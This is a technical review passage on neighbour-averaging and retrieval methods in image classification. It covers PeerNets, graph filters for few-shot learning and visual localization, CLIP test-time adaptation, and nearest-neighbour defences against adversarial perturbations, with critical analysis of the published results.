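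A perturbation therefore passes through roughly two thirds of a residual network before it reaches the first lookup, and those layers may turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the features. If the first lookup still finds suitable neighbours, the remaining blocks work on features from unperturbed images, and the second lookup has little to correct. Otherwise, the second lookup starts from the wrong features.

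Svoboda and colleagues made patchwork pictures from other photographs, called "Franken-images", which give some idea of what the lookups select. The classifier never receives these pictures, because the network averages features, not colours. They show that peers can supply something recognisable, but the paper does not report how often the selected pixels come from images of the right class, which determines whether averaging helps or mixes the classes.

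### One perturbation for every image

The most detailed tests use universal perturbations, each a single noise image v that an attacker computes once for a network and adds to every input. Svoboda and colleagues generated v with an existing method that goes through a set of images and adjusts v whenever adding it to an image doesn't change the network's prediction. They computed a separate v for each network, so the PeerNets were tested against noise designed for them.

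The strength ρ is the maximum L2 length of v, as a fraction of the average L2 length of the training images. If ρ is 0.08, colour values run from 0 to 1 with a root mean square of about 0.5, and v is spread evenly, each value changes by up to about 0.04, or 10/255.

On CIFAR-10, they also tested two other defences. BReLU with Gaussian noise caps the activations and trains the network on noisy images. MagNet places separately trained modules in front of a classifier to detect and repair perturbed images. In the table, "wide" networks have twice as many features in their last two groups of blocks, and the remaining numbers are percentages.

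| Network | N | M | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, ρ = 0.04 | Accuracy, ρ = 0.08 | Accuracy, ρ = 0.10 | Fooling rate, ρ = 0.04 | Fooling rate, ρ = 0.08 | Fooling rate, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | – | – | 92.73 | 55.27 | 26.84 | 22.74 | 44.42 | 73.14 | 77.34 |
| ResNet-32, wide | – | – | 94.17 | 44.51 | 16.65 | 12.58 | 55.32 | 83.40 | 87.58 |
| BReLU with Gaussian noise | – | – | 87.44 | 87.01 | 74.57 | 61.91 | 6.30 | 23.99 | 37.48 |
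| MagNet | – | – | 92.70 | 57.09 | 29.48 | 25.61 | 42.50 | 70.50 | 74.35 |
| PeerNet | 50 | 1 | 88.18 | 87.27 | 82.43 | 69.33 | 7.98 | 14.08 | 28.80 |
| PeerNet | 50 | 10 | 89.30 | 87.27 | 83.32 | 70.01 | 7.13 | 12.99 | 28.31 |
| PeerNet | 100 | 5 | 89.19 | 87.33 | 83.37 | 70.11 | 7.43 | 13.20 | 28.19 |
| PeerNet, wide | 50 | 10 | 90.72 | 85.26 | 75.46 | 60.75 | 11.05 | 22.20 | 38.14 |
| PeerNet, wide | 100 | 5 | 90.65 | 85.35 | 75.94 | 61.10 | 11.25 | 21.82 | 37.77 |

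At ρ = 0.08, ResNet-32 labels 26.84% of the images correctly, and the PeerNet with N = 50 and M = 10 labels 83.32% correctly. The two networks differ little apart from the added layers and the training settings. In one example from the 2018 version of Svoboda and colleagues' paper, a perturbation changes ResNet-32's label for a car from "automobile" to "cat" at ρ = 0.08 and to "bird" at ρ = 0.10, while the PeerNet still labels the car correctly at ρ = 0.10.

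MagNet hardly improves on the undefended network. Svoboda and colleagues attribute the PeerNet's advantage over MagNet to training the whole network together, which they think makes the features more robust. This comparison can't confirm that, because the two defences differ in too many other ways.

BReLU with Gaussian noise is more competitive. Against weak universal noise (ρ = 0.04), it is within 0.3 points of the PeerNet's accuracy and has a slightly lower fooling rate, without searching stored images for neighbours. The PeerNet is 8.75 points more accurate at 0.08, 8.1 points more accurate at 0.10, and also more accurate on clean images. But the wide PeerNet is only about one point ahead at 0.08 and about one point behind at 0.10.

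On MNIST's handwritten digits, LeNet-5's accuracy drops from 98.6% on clean images to 33.9% at ρ = 0.4 and 14.1% at ρ = 0.6. The PeerNet's drops from 98.2% to 93.3% and 87.7%. At ρ = 1.0, where the noise can have as large a norm as an average image, LeNet-5 is 8.2% accurate and the PeerNet 50.1%.

The MNIST results also show that the attack does not always find the best perturbation available to it. LeNet-5's fooling rate falls slightly, from 92.2% to 91.7%, as ρ rises from 0.8 to 1.0, even though every perturbation permitted at 0.8 is also permitted at 1.0. The accuracies in these tests are therefore upper limits that a better search could lower. A universal perturbation is also a restricted kind of attack, because the same v has to work for every image. An attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each image has more freedom.

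The perturbations against PeerNets also look different, with more localised structures and strong noise in the background but less in the centre, where the object usually is. Svoboda and colleagues attribute this to an attempt to mislead the neighbour search. That explanation fits the layer's design, but it is based on looking at the pictures, and they did not measure how many neighbours the noise replaced.

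### The loss on clean images

In their conference abstract, Svoboda and colleagues claim up to three times more robustness "with almost no drop in accuracy", but "almost no drop" is a fair description only of the result on MNIST, where accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points. It falls by 3.43 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.23 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rises from 7.27% to 10.70%, so the PeerNet makes about 47% more mistakes than the ordinary network.

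The factor of three is only a rough fit for the universal perturbations. The ordinary network's fooling rate is 5.6 times the PeerNet's on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.08, but at most 2.1 times the PeerNet's on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 percentages are as follows.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, ρ = 0.02 | Accuracy, ρ = 0.04 | Accuracy, ρ = 0.06 | Fooling rate, ρ = 0.02 | Fooling rate, ρ = 0.04 | Fooling rate, ρ = 0.06 |
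|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 71.63 | 45.49 | 20.99 | 12.74 | 49.78 | 77.64 | 86.56 |
| PeerNet | 66.40 | 61.47 | 52.61 | 44.64 | 23.65 | 38.59 | 49.54 |
| PeerNet, wide | 70.66 | 63.71 | 56.40 | 36.74 | 22.84 | 35.01 | 59.76 |

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common perturbed inputs are. On a mix of clean CIFAR-10 images and images with the universal perturbation at ρ = 0.08, the PeerNet has the higher overall accuracy once about 6% of the images are perturbed. On CIFAR-100 at ρ = 0.04, the break-even point is about 14%.

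Svoboda and colleagues attribute the loss to averaging in feature space. This agrees with the error analysis for neighbour averages, in which x̄ − c, the distance between the average and the clean representation, remains even without a perturbation. But the residual PeerNets also trained with half the batch size and a tenth of the initial learning rate of the ordinary networks, and the paper reports no ordinary network trained with those settings, so it is uncertain how much of the loss comes from averaging.

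### Wider networks

Svoboda and colleagues expected more capacity to recover some of the lost accuracy, so they doubled the number of features in the later blocks. Clean accuracy rose from 89.30% to 90.72% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.40% to 70.66% on CIFAR-100. They report that doubling the features does not raise the fooling rate as much as it does for the ordinary networks.

The CIFAR-10 figures support this claim only for weak perturbations. At ρ = 0.04, widening raises the fooling rate by 3.9 points for the PeerNet and 10.9 points for ResNet-32. At 0.08 the increases are 9.2 and 10.3 points, and at 0.10 they are 9.8 and 10.2. Widening also does not close the gap on clean images between networks of equal width, because ResNet-32 benefits too. The narrow PeerNet is 3.43 points behind the narrow ResNet-32, and the wide PeerNet is 3.45 points behind the wide ResNet-32.

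On CIFAR-100, widening helps more. The wide PeerNet is more accurate than the narrow one on clean images and at ρ = 0.02 and 0.04, but 7.9 points less accurate at ρ = 0.06. Its clean accuracy comes within one point of ResNet-110's, but that ResNet-110 is narrow, and the results do not include a wide one.

### How many peers, and how many draws

With 50 peers, raising M from 1 to 10 increases clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.12 points and accuracy at ρ = 0.08 by 0.89 points. A single random set of 50 images, one thousandth of the training set, therefore provides most of the protection, and the repeated draws mainly recover some of the clean accuracy.

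Using 100 peers and five runs instead of 50 peers and ten runs changes accuracy by at most 0.11 points in the narrow network. Both settings draw 500 images in total, so this comparison does not test the effect of using many more peers. A larger store should contain closer neighbours for each pixel, which would bring the average closer to the clean representation, but it would also give an attacker more stored vectors to steer towards. K stays at 10 throughout, and the experiments do not compare different positions for the layers or test one layer without the other.

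### Cost and larger data

Training on a batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images takes 0.15 seconds with the peer regularization layers and 0.07 seconds without them. At test time, 100 images take 1.5 seconds with a graph of 100 peers, compared with 0.4 seconds for the ordinary network. If the 1.5 seconds is for a single run, averaging over five runs takes about 7.5 seconds, almost 19 times as long as the ordinary network takes. Svoboda and colleagues say the code is unoptimised and expect that it could be much faster.

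The number of comparisons behind these times grows quickly. A full search compares each of the n positions in the test image with each of the n positions in each of N peers, for a total of N × n² comparisons per image and layer. For 100 peers and feature maps of 8 × 8 positions, that is about 410,000. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger photographs. With five peers per class and feature maps of 28 × 28 positions, one lookup for one image would need about three billion comparisons, and averaging over several sets of peers would multiply that by the number of sets. An approximate search would need fewer comparisons but might miss some of the nearest neighbours.

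Svoboda and colleagues left a theoretical analysis and tests on data of ImageNet's size to future work, and it is unclear whether anyone has since run such tests. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists an independent implementation from October 2018 that was last changed that December. The 2019 style-transfer network applies the attention formula to other pictures, but it draws its neighbours from a style image instead of a sample of training photographs, and it is designed to produce convincing paintings, not to resist attacks. The evidence for the layer as a defence therefore comes from small images, with at most 100 classes.

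## Fixed graph filters on the features of a trained network

PeerNets have to learn their features and their lookup together. A simpler method is to freeze a trained network and smooth only the features it produces. The frozen network turns each image into one vector. A graph links each vector to its neighbours, and a graph filter with no learned weights smooths the vectors over this graph. A simple classifier or a search for the closest match then uses the smoothed vectors.

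### Two filters of the same kind

Hu, Gripon and Pateux (2020), in *Graph-based Interpolation of Feature Vectors for Accurate Few-Shot Classification*, designed such a filter for few-shot classification, where a classifier has to learn new classes from as little as one labelled image each. With one row of F per image, the smoothed features are

(αI + E)ᵐ F.

E is the adjacency matrix of a symmetric k-nearest-neighbour graph with cosine similarity, normalised by dividing each weight by the square root of the product of the two images' row sums. α is the weight on an image's own features, and m is the number of steps.

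Lassance, Latif and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Visual Localization via Graph Filtering*, worked out where a photograph was taken, using the filter

(I − aL)ᵐ s,

where s holds the feature vectors and L = I − E. In each step an image keeps a share 1 − a of its own vector and adds a times the weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors.

These filters belong to one family, because αI + E = (1 + α)(I − aL) with a = 1/(1 + α), and the factor 1 + α scales all vectors equally. Hu and colleagues used α = 0.5, which corresponds to a = 0.67, with three steps when each class had one labelled image. Lassance and colleagues used a = 0.1 with 19 steps.

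Three images A, B and C have feature vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarities are 0.80 for A and B, 0.96 for B and C, and 0.60 for A and C. With k = 1, only the edges between A and B and between B and C remain. The row sums are 0.80, 1.76 and 0.96, so the normalised weights are 0.80/√(0.80 × 1.76) = 0.67 for A and B, and 0.74 for B and C. With α = 0.5, A's new vector is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.04, 0.40).

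| Image | Vector before | Direction before | Vector after one step, α = 0.5 | Direction after, α = 0.5 | Direction after, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0° | (1.04, 0.40) | 21° | 2° |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 37° | (1.52, 0.89) | 30° | 36° |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 53° | (0.89, 0.84) | 43° | 52° |

The step with α = 0.5 narrows the spread of directions from 53° to 22°. B's vector also becomes the longest, because B has two neighbours. A step with α = 0.1 narrows the spread by less than 4°, so it takes many such steps to have much effect.

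The localization work began with a cruder filter, Aᵐs with m = 2, in *Improved Visual Localization via Graph Smoothing* (Lassance, Latif and colleagues, 2019). Each row of A sums to 1 and has zero weight on the image's own vector, so the filter corresponds to a = 1. The next table gives the factor by which each filter multiplies a pattern of frequency λ, relative to frequency zero.

| Frequency λ | α = 0.5, three steps | A, two steps | a = 0.1, 19 steps |
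|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.04 | 1 | 0.01 |

All three filters keep about four fifths of a slow variation and remove most of the variation at middle frequencies. But at a frequency of exactly 2, the top of the scale, two steps of A change nothing, because A has no self-loops and the second step undoes the first. This frequency occurs only if the graph's nodes split into two groups with edges only between the groups, which is unlikely with real photographs. Small steps avoid this problem on any graph.

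### Learning a class from one photograph

Hu and colleagues trained their extractor on a set of base classes and then drew five new classes for each task. Each task had one or five labelled images per class and 75 unlabelled images to classify. The graph joined all of them, so with one labelled image per class it had 80 nodes, 75 of them test inputs. After filtering, they trained a logistic regression on the labelled vectors, which took less than a second, and applied it to the rest. The noise in this setting comes from the transfer because, in their view, some of the extractor's features are specialised for the base classes and irrelevant to the new ones.

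The closest comparison without a graph is S2M2_R, the method that supplied the extractor's training procedure. For the filter, the table gives percentages averaged over 10,000 random tasks, with a wide residual network as the extractor. CUB contains bird photographs, and the other two data sets contain general objects.

| Data | S2M2_R, 1 label | Graph filter, 1 label | S2M2_R, 5 labels | Graph filter, 5 labels |
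|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 64.93 | 76.50 | 83.18 | 85.23 |
| CUB | 80.68 | 88.35 | 90.85 | 92.14 |
| CIFAR-FS | 74.81 | 83.90 | 87.47 | 88.76 |
| Extractor from miniImageNet, new classes from CUB | 48.24 | 58.63 | 70.44 | 73.46 |

The gain is 8 to 12 points with one label per class and 1 to 3 points with five. Much of it comes from using the unlabelled images, which S2M2_R does not use. LaplacianShot, which also uses them, reached 74.86% and 84.13% on miniImageNet with one and five labels per class, so the filter leads it by 1.6 and 1.1 points. When a smaller extractor was trained on miniImageNet and tested on CUB, LaplacianShot led by almost four points with one label per class. Hu and colleagues chose the values of α, k and m that gave the best results and do not describe a separate set of tasks for choosing them, which may slightly inflate the filter's scores.

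Accuracy on miniImageNet fell when Hu and colleagues replaced the fixed filter with networks that learn their weights. With a graph convolutional network, it fell by 0.6 points with one label and 0.7 with five. A graph attention network, the type from which PeerNets took their learned weights, reached only 65.38% with one label and 76.00% with five. The five-label result is 7 points below S2M2_R without a graph. Hu and colleagues think the fixed filter did best because it has fewer parameters to fit.

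The effects of the settings largely matched the analysis of denoising and mixing. Each class had 16 images in the graph on average, so k = 15 could have joined every image to the rest of its class. A smaller k worked better, which Hu and colleagues take to mean that distant similarities are noisy and that the graph does not match the classes perfectly. With a large k and a small α, a single step was best because further steps mixed the classes. With k at 5 or 10, accuracy hardly depended on α or on the number of steps, up to three. For five labels per class, they chose a milder filter with one step, α = 0.75 and k = 15.

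### Finding where a photograph was taken

A visual localization system compares a new photograph with a database of photographs from known places and returns the position of the closest match. Lassance and colleagues collected street images, mostly taken from vehicles, from the public archive Mapillary. The Adelaide database has 24,263 images from an area of about 10 km², and the Sydney database has 117,860 from about 200 km². They took features from NetVLAD, a network trained on images of Pittsburgh to recognise places despite changes of viewpoint and appearance, and compressed the features to 4,096 numbers per image.

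Unlike every neighbour graph described so far, their graph does not use the features to decide which images are neighbours. Two images share an edge if their GPS positions are close or if they are at most three frames apart in the same recording. The edge weight is the sum of a term that falls with distance, a term for frame order and a term for cosine similarity, but the similarity term applies only to images already connected by position or frame order. (Both papers omit the minus sign from the exponent of the distance term, which would favour distant images. The review chapter by Lassance and colleagues includes it.) A photograph spoiled by glare therefore keeps its correct neighbours, which a search by features might miss.

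They filtered only the stored images, only the test images, or both. The table below shows results from the 2021 version. Each cell gives the share of test images placed within 25 m of their true position, then the median error. The shares for the 2019 filter are within 1.5 percentage points of these.

| Test images | No filter | Stored images only | Test images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
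| Adelaide, validation | 66.84%, 8.76 m | 76.09%, 6.90 m | 69.92%, 13.04 m | 79.22%, 8.86 m |
| Adelaide, test | 44.63%, 110.66 m | 50.44%, 24.30 m | 46.32%, 41.84 m | 52.06%, 22.66 m |
| Sydney, easy | 49.45%, 28.25 m | 55.28%, 14.12 m | 55.46%, 18.77 m | 63.75%, 11.93 m |
| Sydney, hard | 13.87%, 4,000 m | 17.33%, 3,253 m | 16.54%, 3,180 m | 24.86%, 1,700 m |

Filtering the stored images helps in every case, and it can run once in advance. It removes oddities only from these references, so any noise in the test image remains. Filtering the test images alone helps less than this in Adelaide and about as much in Sydney. On the Adelaide validation images, it raises the median error from 8.76 to 13.04 m but places more images within 25 m. Averaging consecutive frames probably corrects some bad frames but makes the positions of good ones less precise.

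Filtering both sides gives the highest accuracy. In Adelaide, the combined gain is about the sum of the separate gains. In Sydney, it exceeds that sum, at 14.3 points versus 11.8 for the easy images and 11.0 versus 6.1 for the hard ones. This may be because a smoothed vector matches another smoothed vector better than it matches an unsmoothed one.

The fall in the Adelaide median from 110.66 to 24.30 m exaggerates the improvement, because the median drops below 25 m once more than half the images are within 25 m. The test images come from only five recordings, and frames from the same drive resemble each other, so the 1.7-point gain from filtering the Adelaide test images alone (25 images out of 1,481) is weak evidence. The Sydney results are more persuasive because Lassance and colleagues tuned all the settings on the Adelaide validation images and kept them unchanged for Sydney.

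The test-side results are hard to interpret because the papers describe the same three-part graph for the test images, and a vehicle that already knows the GPS position of its photographs doesn't need to look it up. Frame order is a more realistic source, but both papers break down the contributions only for filtering the stored images. For those, frame order alone raised the 2021 share from 44.63% to 47.47%, GPS alone raised it to 49.42%, and the two together raised it to 50.17%. Adding cosine similarity brought it to 50.44%, which is four more images, so nearly all the benefit came from information that was not in the features.

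Accuracy rose with the number of steps up to about 20 and then declined, although 40 steps were still better than none. With the stronger 2019 filter, accuracy was highest at 2 steps, and 10 steps were still better than none.

Lassance and colleagues also tried the filter on landmark retrieval, where a system ranks database photographs by similarity to a query. Without GPS or frame order, they used labels to connect stored photographs of the same landmark in the graph. Mean average precision, a score for how high the right photographs rank, rose from 38.5 to 47.67 on the hard Oxford queries and from 56.3 to 76.04 on the hard Paris ones. Lassance and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because competing methods do not normally use these labels.

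### When one prediction depends on the others

PeerNets connect each test image only to stored images, so once the stored images are fixed, the prediction for one test image doesn't depend on the others. The few-shot filter connects test inputs to one another, so its prediction for one input can depend on the rest. If image C is removed from the three-image example, A and B become each other's only neighbours, with a normalised weight of 1. One step with α = 0.5 then turns B to 12° instead of 30°, although neither image A nor image B has changed.

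Hu and colleagues found that the method's accuracy depends on how many test images it processes together. Five labels per class and a single test image gave about the same accuracy as one label per class and 100 test images. Accuracy also depended strongly on the mix of classes, which they tested by giving the method 100 test images from two classes and varying the split from 50/50 to 1/99. Unequal classes form communities of unequal size in the graph, and they saw no direct way to correct this without knowing the proportions. They also note that the method suits batches better than a stream, since each batch needs a new graph and a new logistic regression.

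A shared graph also lets one user's images influence another user's predictions, because someone who can add images to the batch can change another image's neighbours without altering that image.

### Adapting vision-language models at test time

More recent work applies these ideas to CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP can classify without examples of the classes (zero-shot) by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of the class names. Test-time adaptation is meant to improve these predictions using the unlabelled test images.

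MS-TTA, from *Unleashing the Potential of All Test Samples* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2025), averages each test image's CLIP vector with those of its k nearest neighbours among earlier test images. The new vector is (1 − α) times the image's own plus α times the neighbours' mean, rescaled to length 1. Here α is the neighbours' weight, the reverse of its meaning in the few-shot filter. At α = 0.8, the neighbours have the same weight as with λ = 4 in the formula for denoising one input. MS-TTA caches the averaged vectors that have confident predictions, along with their predicted labels, and adds the cache's vote to CLIP's own prediction.

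Han and colleagues tested the method on four variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-A has unmodified photographs that an earlier network misclassified, ImageNet-R has paintings, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch has drawings, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set. The middle column shows their own baseline, which uses the cache without averaging.

| Test set | CLIP, % | With cache, % | With cache and averaging, % |
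|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 49.89 | 64.36 | 64.63 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.65 | 80.11 | 81.08 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.24 | 49.89 | 51.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.88 | 65.11 | 65.57 |
| Mean | 59.42 | 64.87 | 65.71 |

Averaging accounts for 0.84 points of the 6.29-point improvement over CLIP. On ten other data sets, from aircraft to textures, it added a mean of 0.90 points to the same baseline. Almost half of that came from a 4.19-point gain on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Gains on the other nine averaged about 0.5 points. Repeated runs on EuroSAT and Flowers102 had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so the EuroSAT gain is much larger than the variation between runs, but some of the other gains are close to it.

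The gain from averaging is small and depends on k. On Flowers102, the score was 72.23% without averaging, 72.92% with two neighbours, 72.35% with eight and 71.90% with sixteen. Han and colleagues chose k and α from these same comparisons, so the best values may not carry over to new data. They also tried α = 1, which leaves the image's own vector out of the average, and it scored at most 0.3 points below the best α on three data sets. This setting resembles PeerNets, except that the final sum still includes CLIP's prediction from the original vector.

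MS-TTA handles images one at a time, so a prediction depends on the images that came before. Methods that process a batch jointly often depend heavily on its composition. *GRAFT* (Rahman and Maass, 2026) describes such methods scoring tens of points below unadapted CLIP when a batch contains only a few of the candidate classes. These methods adjust each class using the images assigned to it. A class with no images in the batch either keeps the text embedding of its name, which is some distance from where its images would be, or attracts images of other classes.

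Like its predecessors, GRAFT uses a graph of test images, but it adds a second graph whose nodes are classes. The edges of the class graph come from the similarity between the class names' vectors, so they do not change with the batch. GRAFT estimates the displacement of each class's images from the vector of the class name, then smooths these displacements over the class graph. A class with many images in the batch keeps its own displacement, while a class with none takes one from its neighbours. GRAFT also estimates how common each class is. In a batch of 64 images with 1,000 possible classes, a class with 16 images starts out about 33 times as likely as a class with none.

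Rahman and Maass report that GRAFT improves on zero-shot CLIP in every setting they tried, across eleven benchmarks and four ImageNet shifts, and that when few classes are present it also beats the methods that tie each class only to its own name. They stress that the mathematics doesn't guarantee these gains, which depend on whether classes with similar names are displaced in similar directions.

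Blur and sensor noise are a different kind of shift from sketches or satellite images. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) found that CLIP's vectors bunch together as such corruption gets worse. Variance shrinks both within and between classes, and accuracy closely follows the variance between classes. This is a problem for neighbour averaging, which brings the classes even closer together whenever some neighbours belong to the wrong class. Bao and colleagues instead adapt the model to increase the variance between classes, and report consistent accuracy gains on several corruption benchmarks.

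Two other methods use neighbour graphs on corrupted images without averaging features in this way. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) links each image in a batch to its nearest neighbour at every batch-normalisation layer and splits the batch into the resulting connected groups. Its benchmarks are corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Efficient and Context-Aware Label Propagation for Zero-/Few-Shot Training-Free Adaptation of Vision-Language Model* (2024) connects each test image to three class names and eight earlier test images, then passes labels along the edges. Its tests include 15 ImageNet corruptions at the highest severity.

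The noise in these results came from unfamiliar classes, traffic and weather, or a change of medium. Nobody chose it to defeat the model, so success against it does not show resistance to an attacker. Lassance and colleagues treat the few-shot filter as a way to learn from little data and discuss adversarial robustness separately, under methods that constrain training.

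## Retrieving similar examples and mixing them with the input

A defence can also use a search index to find an input's neighbours, without building a graph over the stored examples. Such an index can hold millions or billions of images, whereas PeerNets sample 50 to 500 at a time.

### Replacing an image's features with those of its neighbours

*Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhao and Cho, 2018) combines an image classifier with an off-the-shelf index. The network, RaCNN, retrieves whole images instead of pixels. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it retrieves them from the training set, which has 50,000 and about 1.3 million images respectively. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it uses a separate set of 531,000 images.

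RaCNN has two feature extractors. One comes from an ordinary classifier, stays frozen, and finds the 5 or 10 stored images at the smallest squared distance. The other, φ, computes new features for the input x and for each retrieved image xₖ, and a learned matrix U compares them:

βₖ = φ(xₖ)ᵀ U φ(x).

A softmax turns the scores βₖ into weights wₖ, and Σ wₖφ(xₖ) replaces φ(x) as the input to the later layers. On the two smaller data sets, training adjusts φ, U and the later layers. On ImageNet, Zhao and Cho saved time by also using the frozen extractor as φ.

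As in PeerNets, the new features are a convex combination of stored ones. The possible combinations form the convex hull of the retrieved features, which Zhao and Cho treat as a local approximation to the surface of real images. They call the replacement a projection, but they train the combination's weights to help the classifier rather than finding the nearest point of the hull, which would take too long to compute.

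The input has more influence on these weights than in the PeerNets formula, where it cancels out. Suppose two retrieved images have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and U is the identity matrix. An input at (2, 1) gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and an input at (1, 2) reverses the weights. An attacker can therefore move the result across the hull without changing which neighbours are retrieved, which matters if the neighbours belong to different classes.

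Zhao and Cho prepare the classifier for this with local mixup. During training they draw random weights, use them to mix the retrieved images' features and labels, and train the network to predict the mixed label. This trains the later layers on points from all over the hull. On CIFAR-10, local mixup also raised accuracy on clean images, from 72.6% to 75.6% with five neighbours and from 79.5% to 80.8% with ten.

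The paper tests the defence against two attackers. The first has the gradients of everything except the retrieval step, which is hidden from it. The second has the frozen extractor and the ordinary classifier from which the extractor was taken. It perturbs the image to fool that classifier and to try to disrupt the retrieval as well. The table gives accuracy in percent against the second attacker, using ten neighbours and local mixup. Attack strength is the root mean square change to a colour value. For ImageNet, a prediction is correct if the right label is among the top five.

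| Data | Attack | Strength | Ordinary network | RaCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | – | 85.2 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 5.1/255 | 4.2 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterated FGSM | 2.3/255 | 2.6 | 54.4 |
| SVHN | None | – | 95.5 | 92.5 |
| SVHN | FGSM | 7.2/255 | 21.6 | 43.5 |
| SVHN | Iterated FGSM | 3.6/255 | 11.2 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet | None | – | 89.0 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 5.1/255 | 11.7 | 14.7 |
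| ImageNet | Iterated FGSM | 1.6/255 | 1.8 | 17.7 |

The comparison favors RaCNN because the attacker follows the gradients of an ordinary classifier and relies on the resulting perturbations to fool RaCNN too. DeepFool shows this most clearly. It stops as soon as it fools the classifier it is attacking, and it leaves RaCNN at 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary network at 0.3%. Neither attacker targets the retrieval and the rest of the network together. Zhao and Cho believe the index adds robustness because it has no gradient, but a missing gradient only makes adversarial perturbations harder to find.

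The gain on ImageNet is small. One likely reason is that the extractor is shared, so a single perturbation disturbs both the choice of neighbours and their weights. In one example, though, the search still returned mostly fish for a perturbed photograph of a fish, although some were of other species.

### A store of fifty billion images

*Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) replaces the whole input with its neighbours. It takes features from one of the last blocks of a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and compresses them to 256 numbers per image. For each test image, it finds the 50 stored images with the nearest features and averages the class probabilities that the network predicts for them, without using the network's prediction for the test image itself. The method needs no further training and no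 labels for the stored images, and the network can classify those images in advance.

Some neighbours show nothing that belongs to any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network is usually unsure about such images, so Dubey and colleagues tried two rules that give them less weight than a plain average would. If s₁, …, s_C are the probabilities for one neighbour, the entropy rule gives it the weight

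|log C + Σ s_c log s_c|,

which is zero when all classes are equally likely. The diversity rule sorts the probabilities from highest to lowest and uses

Σ (ŝ₁ − ŝₘ)³, with m running from 2 to 21.

These rules give very different weights to a neighbour when the network's prediction for it is split evenly between two classes. With 1,000 classes, the entropy rule gives such a neighbour a weight of 6.2, compared with 6.9 for one that the network is certain about. The diversity rule gives them weights of 2.4 and 20. It worked best with the web stores. With a billion images, it raised accuracy under attack from 41.5% to 46.2% when the attacker had access to the ResNet-50, whereas the entropy rule raised it to 42.9%. On the ImageNet training set, all three rules performed the same, probably because the network is nearly certain about images it was trained on.

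The next table uses the diversity rule and a perturbation whose L2 norm is 6% of the image's, which for a typical image means changes of around 8/255. The attacker runs ten steps of PGD without knowing about the neighbour search, using gradients from the ResNet-50 itself or from a smaller ResNet-18. The lower rows show defences that Dubey and colleagues compared with their own. All figures are percentages.

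| Defence | Clean | Attack with ResNet-50 gradients | Attack with ResNet-18 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Neighbours from ImageNet, 1.3 million | 47.1 | 28.6 | 31.2 |
| Neighbours from Flickr, 100 million | 61.3 | 30.9 | 39.5 |
| Social media, matching hashtags, 1 billion | 68.1 | 46.2 | 58.7 |
| Social media, random, 50 billion | 67.6 | 42.7 | 49.1 |
| Averaging over random crops | 65.2 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
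| Image quilting | 41.4 | 37.9 | 61.8 |

When the attacker has the ResNet-50, using a billion images is 0.6 points better than averaging predictions for random crops of the test image. Under the ResNet-18 attack it is 7.5 points better, but image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of other images, beats both. Dubey and colleagues also tested RaCNN with a ResNet-18 and measured 60.9% on clean images and 25.9% under attack.

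In their view, these accuracies overstate the attacker's success, because many errors are between similar classes, such as a golden retriever labelled as a labrador. Someone trying to pass off a forbidden image as harmless would need a much bigger change of label.

Dubey and colleagues then designed two attacks that use a copy of the store. One adds the loss gradients of the image's neighbours, scaled by 0.05, to the image's own gradient. The other doesn't use the classifier. It pushes the image's features away from those of its original neighbours, so that the search returns different ones. When the attacker has the defender's exact store of a billion images, they find only "limited robustness". When the attacker has a different store, the feature attack becomes stronger as that store grows, and much stronger as it shares more images with the defender's.

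The defence therefore depends on keeping the store secret. Dubey and colleagues accept that this is insecure against an attacker who knows everything, but argue that in practice an attacker would find it hard to assemble the same hundreds of millions of images. A defender who relies on that difficulty can't use a public data set such as ImageNet or the Flickr collection as the store.

Accuracy also depends on which layer's features are used for the search. With earlier layers, accuracy fell less as the perturbation grew but started lower because their features respond to differences unrelated to what the picture shows.

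### Mixing with random images

The other images do not have to resemble the input. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, blend the test image x, pixel by pixel, with a randomly drawn training image xₛ:

αx + (1 − α)xₛ.

The method repeats this 30 times with different images and averages the predictions. It works on networks trained with mixup, which learn from blends of two random images whose labels are blended in the same proportions. Given a blend of 60% cat and 40% dog, such a network should predict roughly 60% cat and 40% dog.

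With α = 0.5, mixing halves an adversarial perturbation from 8/255 to 4/255. The attacker also did not design the perturbation for the mixed input. The drawback is that xₛ contributes its own class to the prediction, so the choice of xₛ matters.

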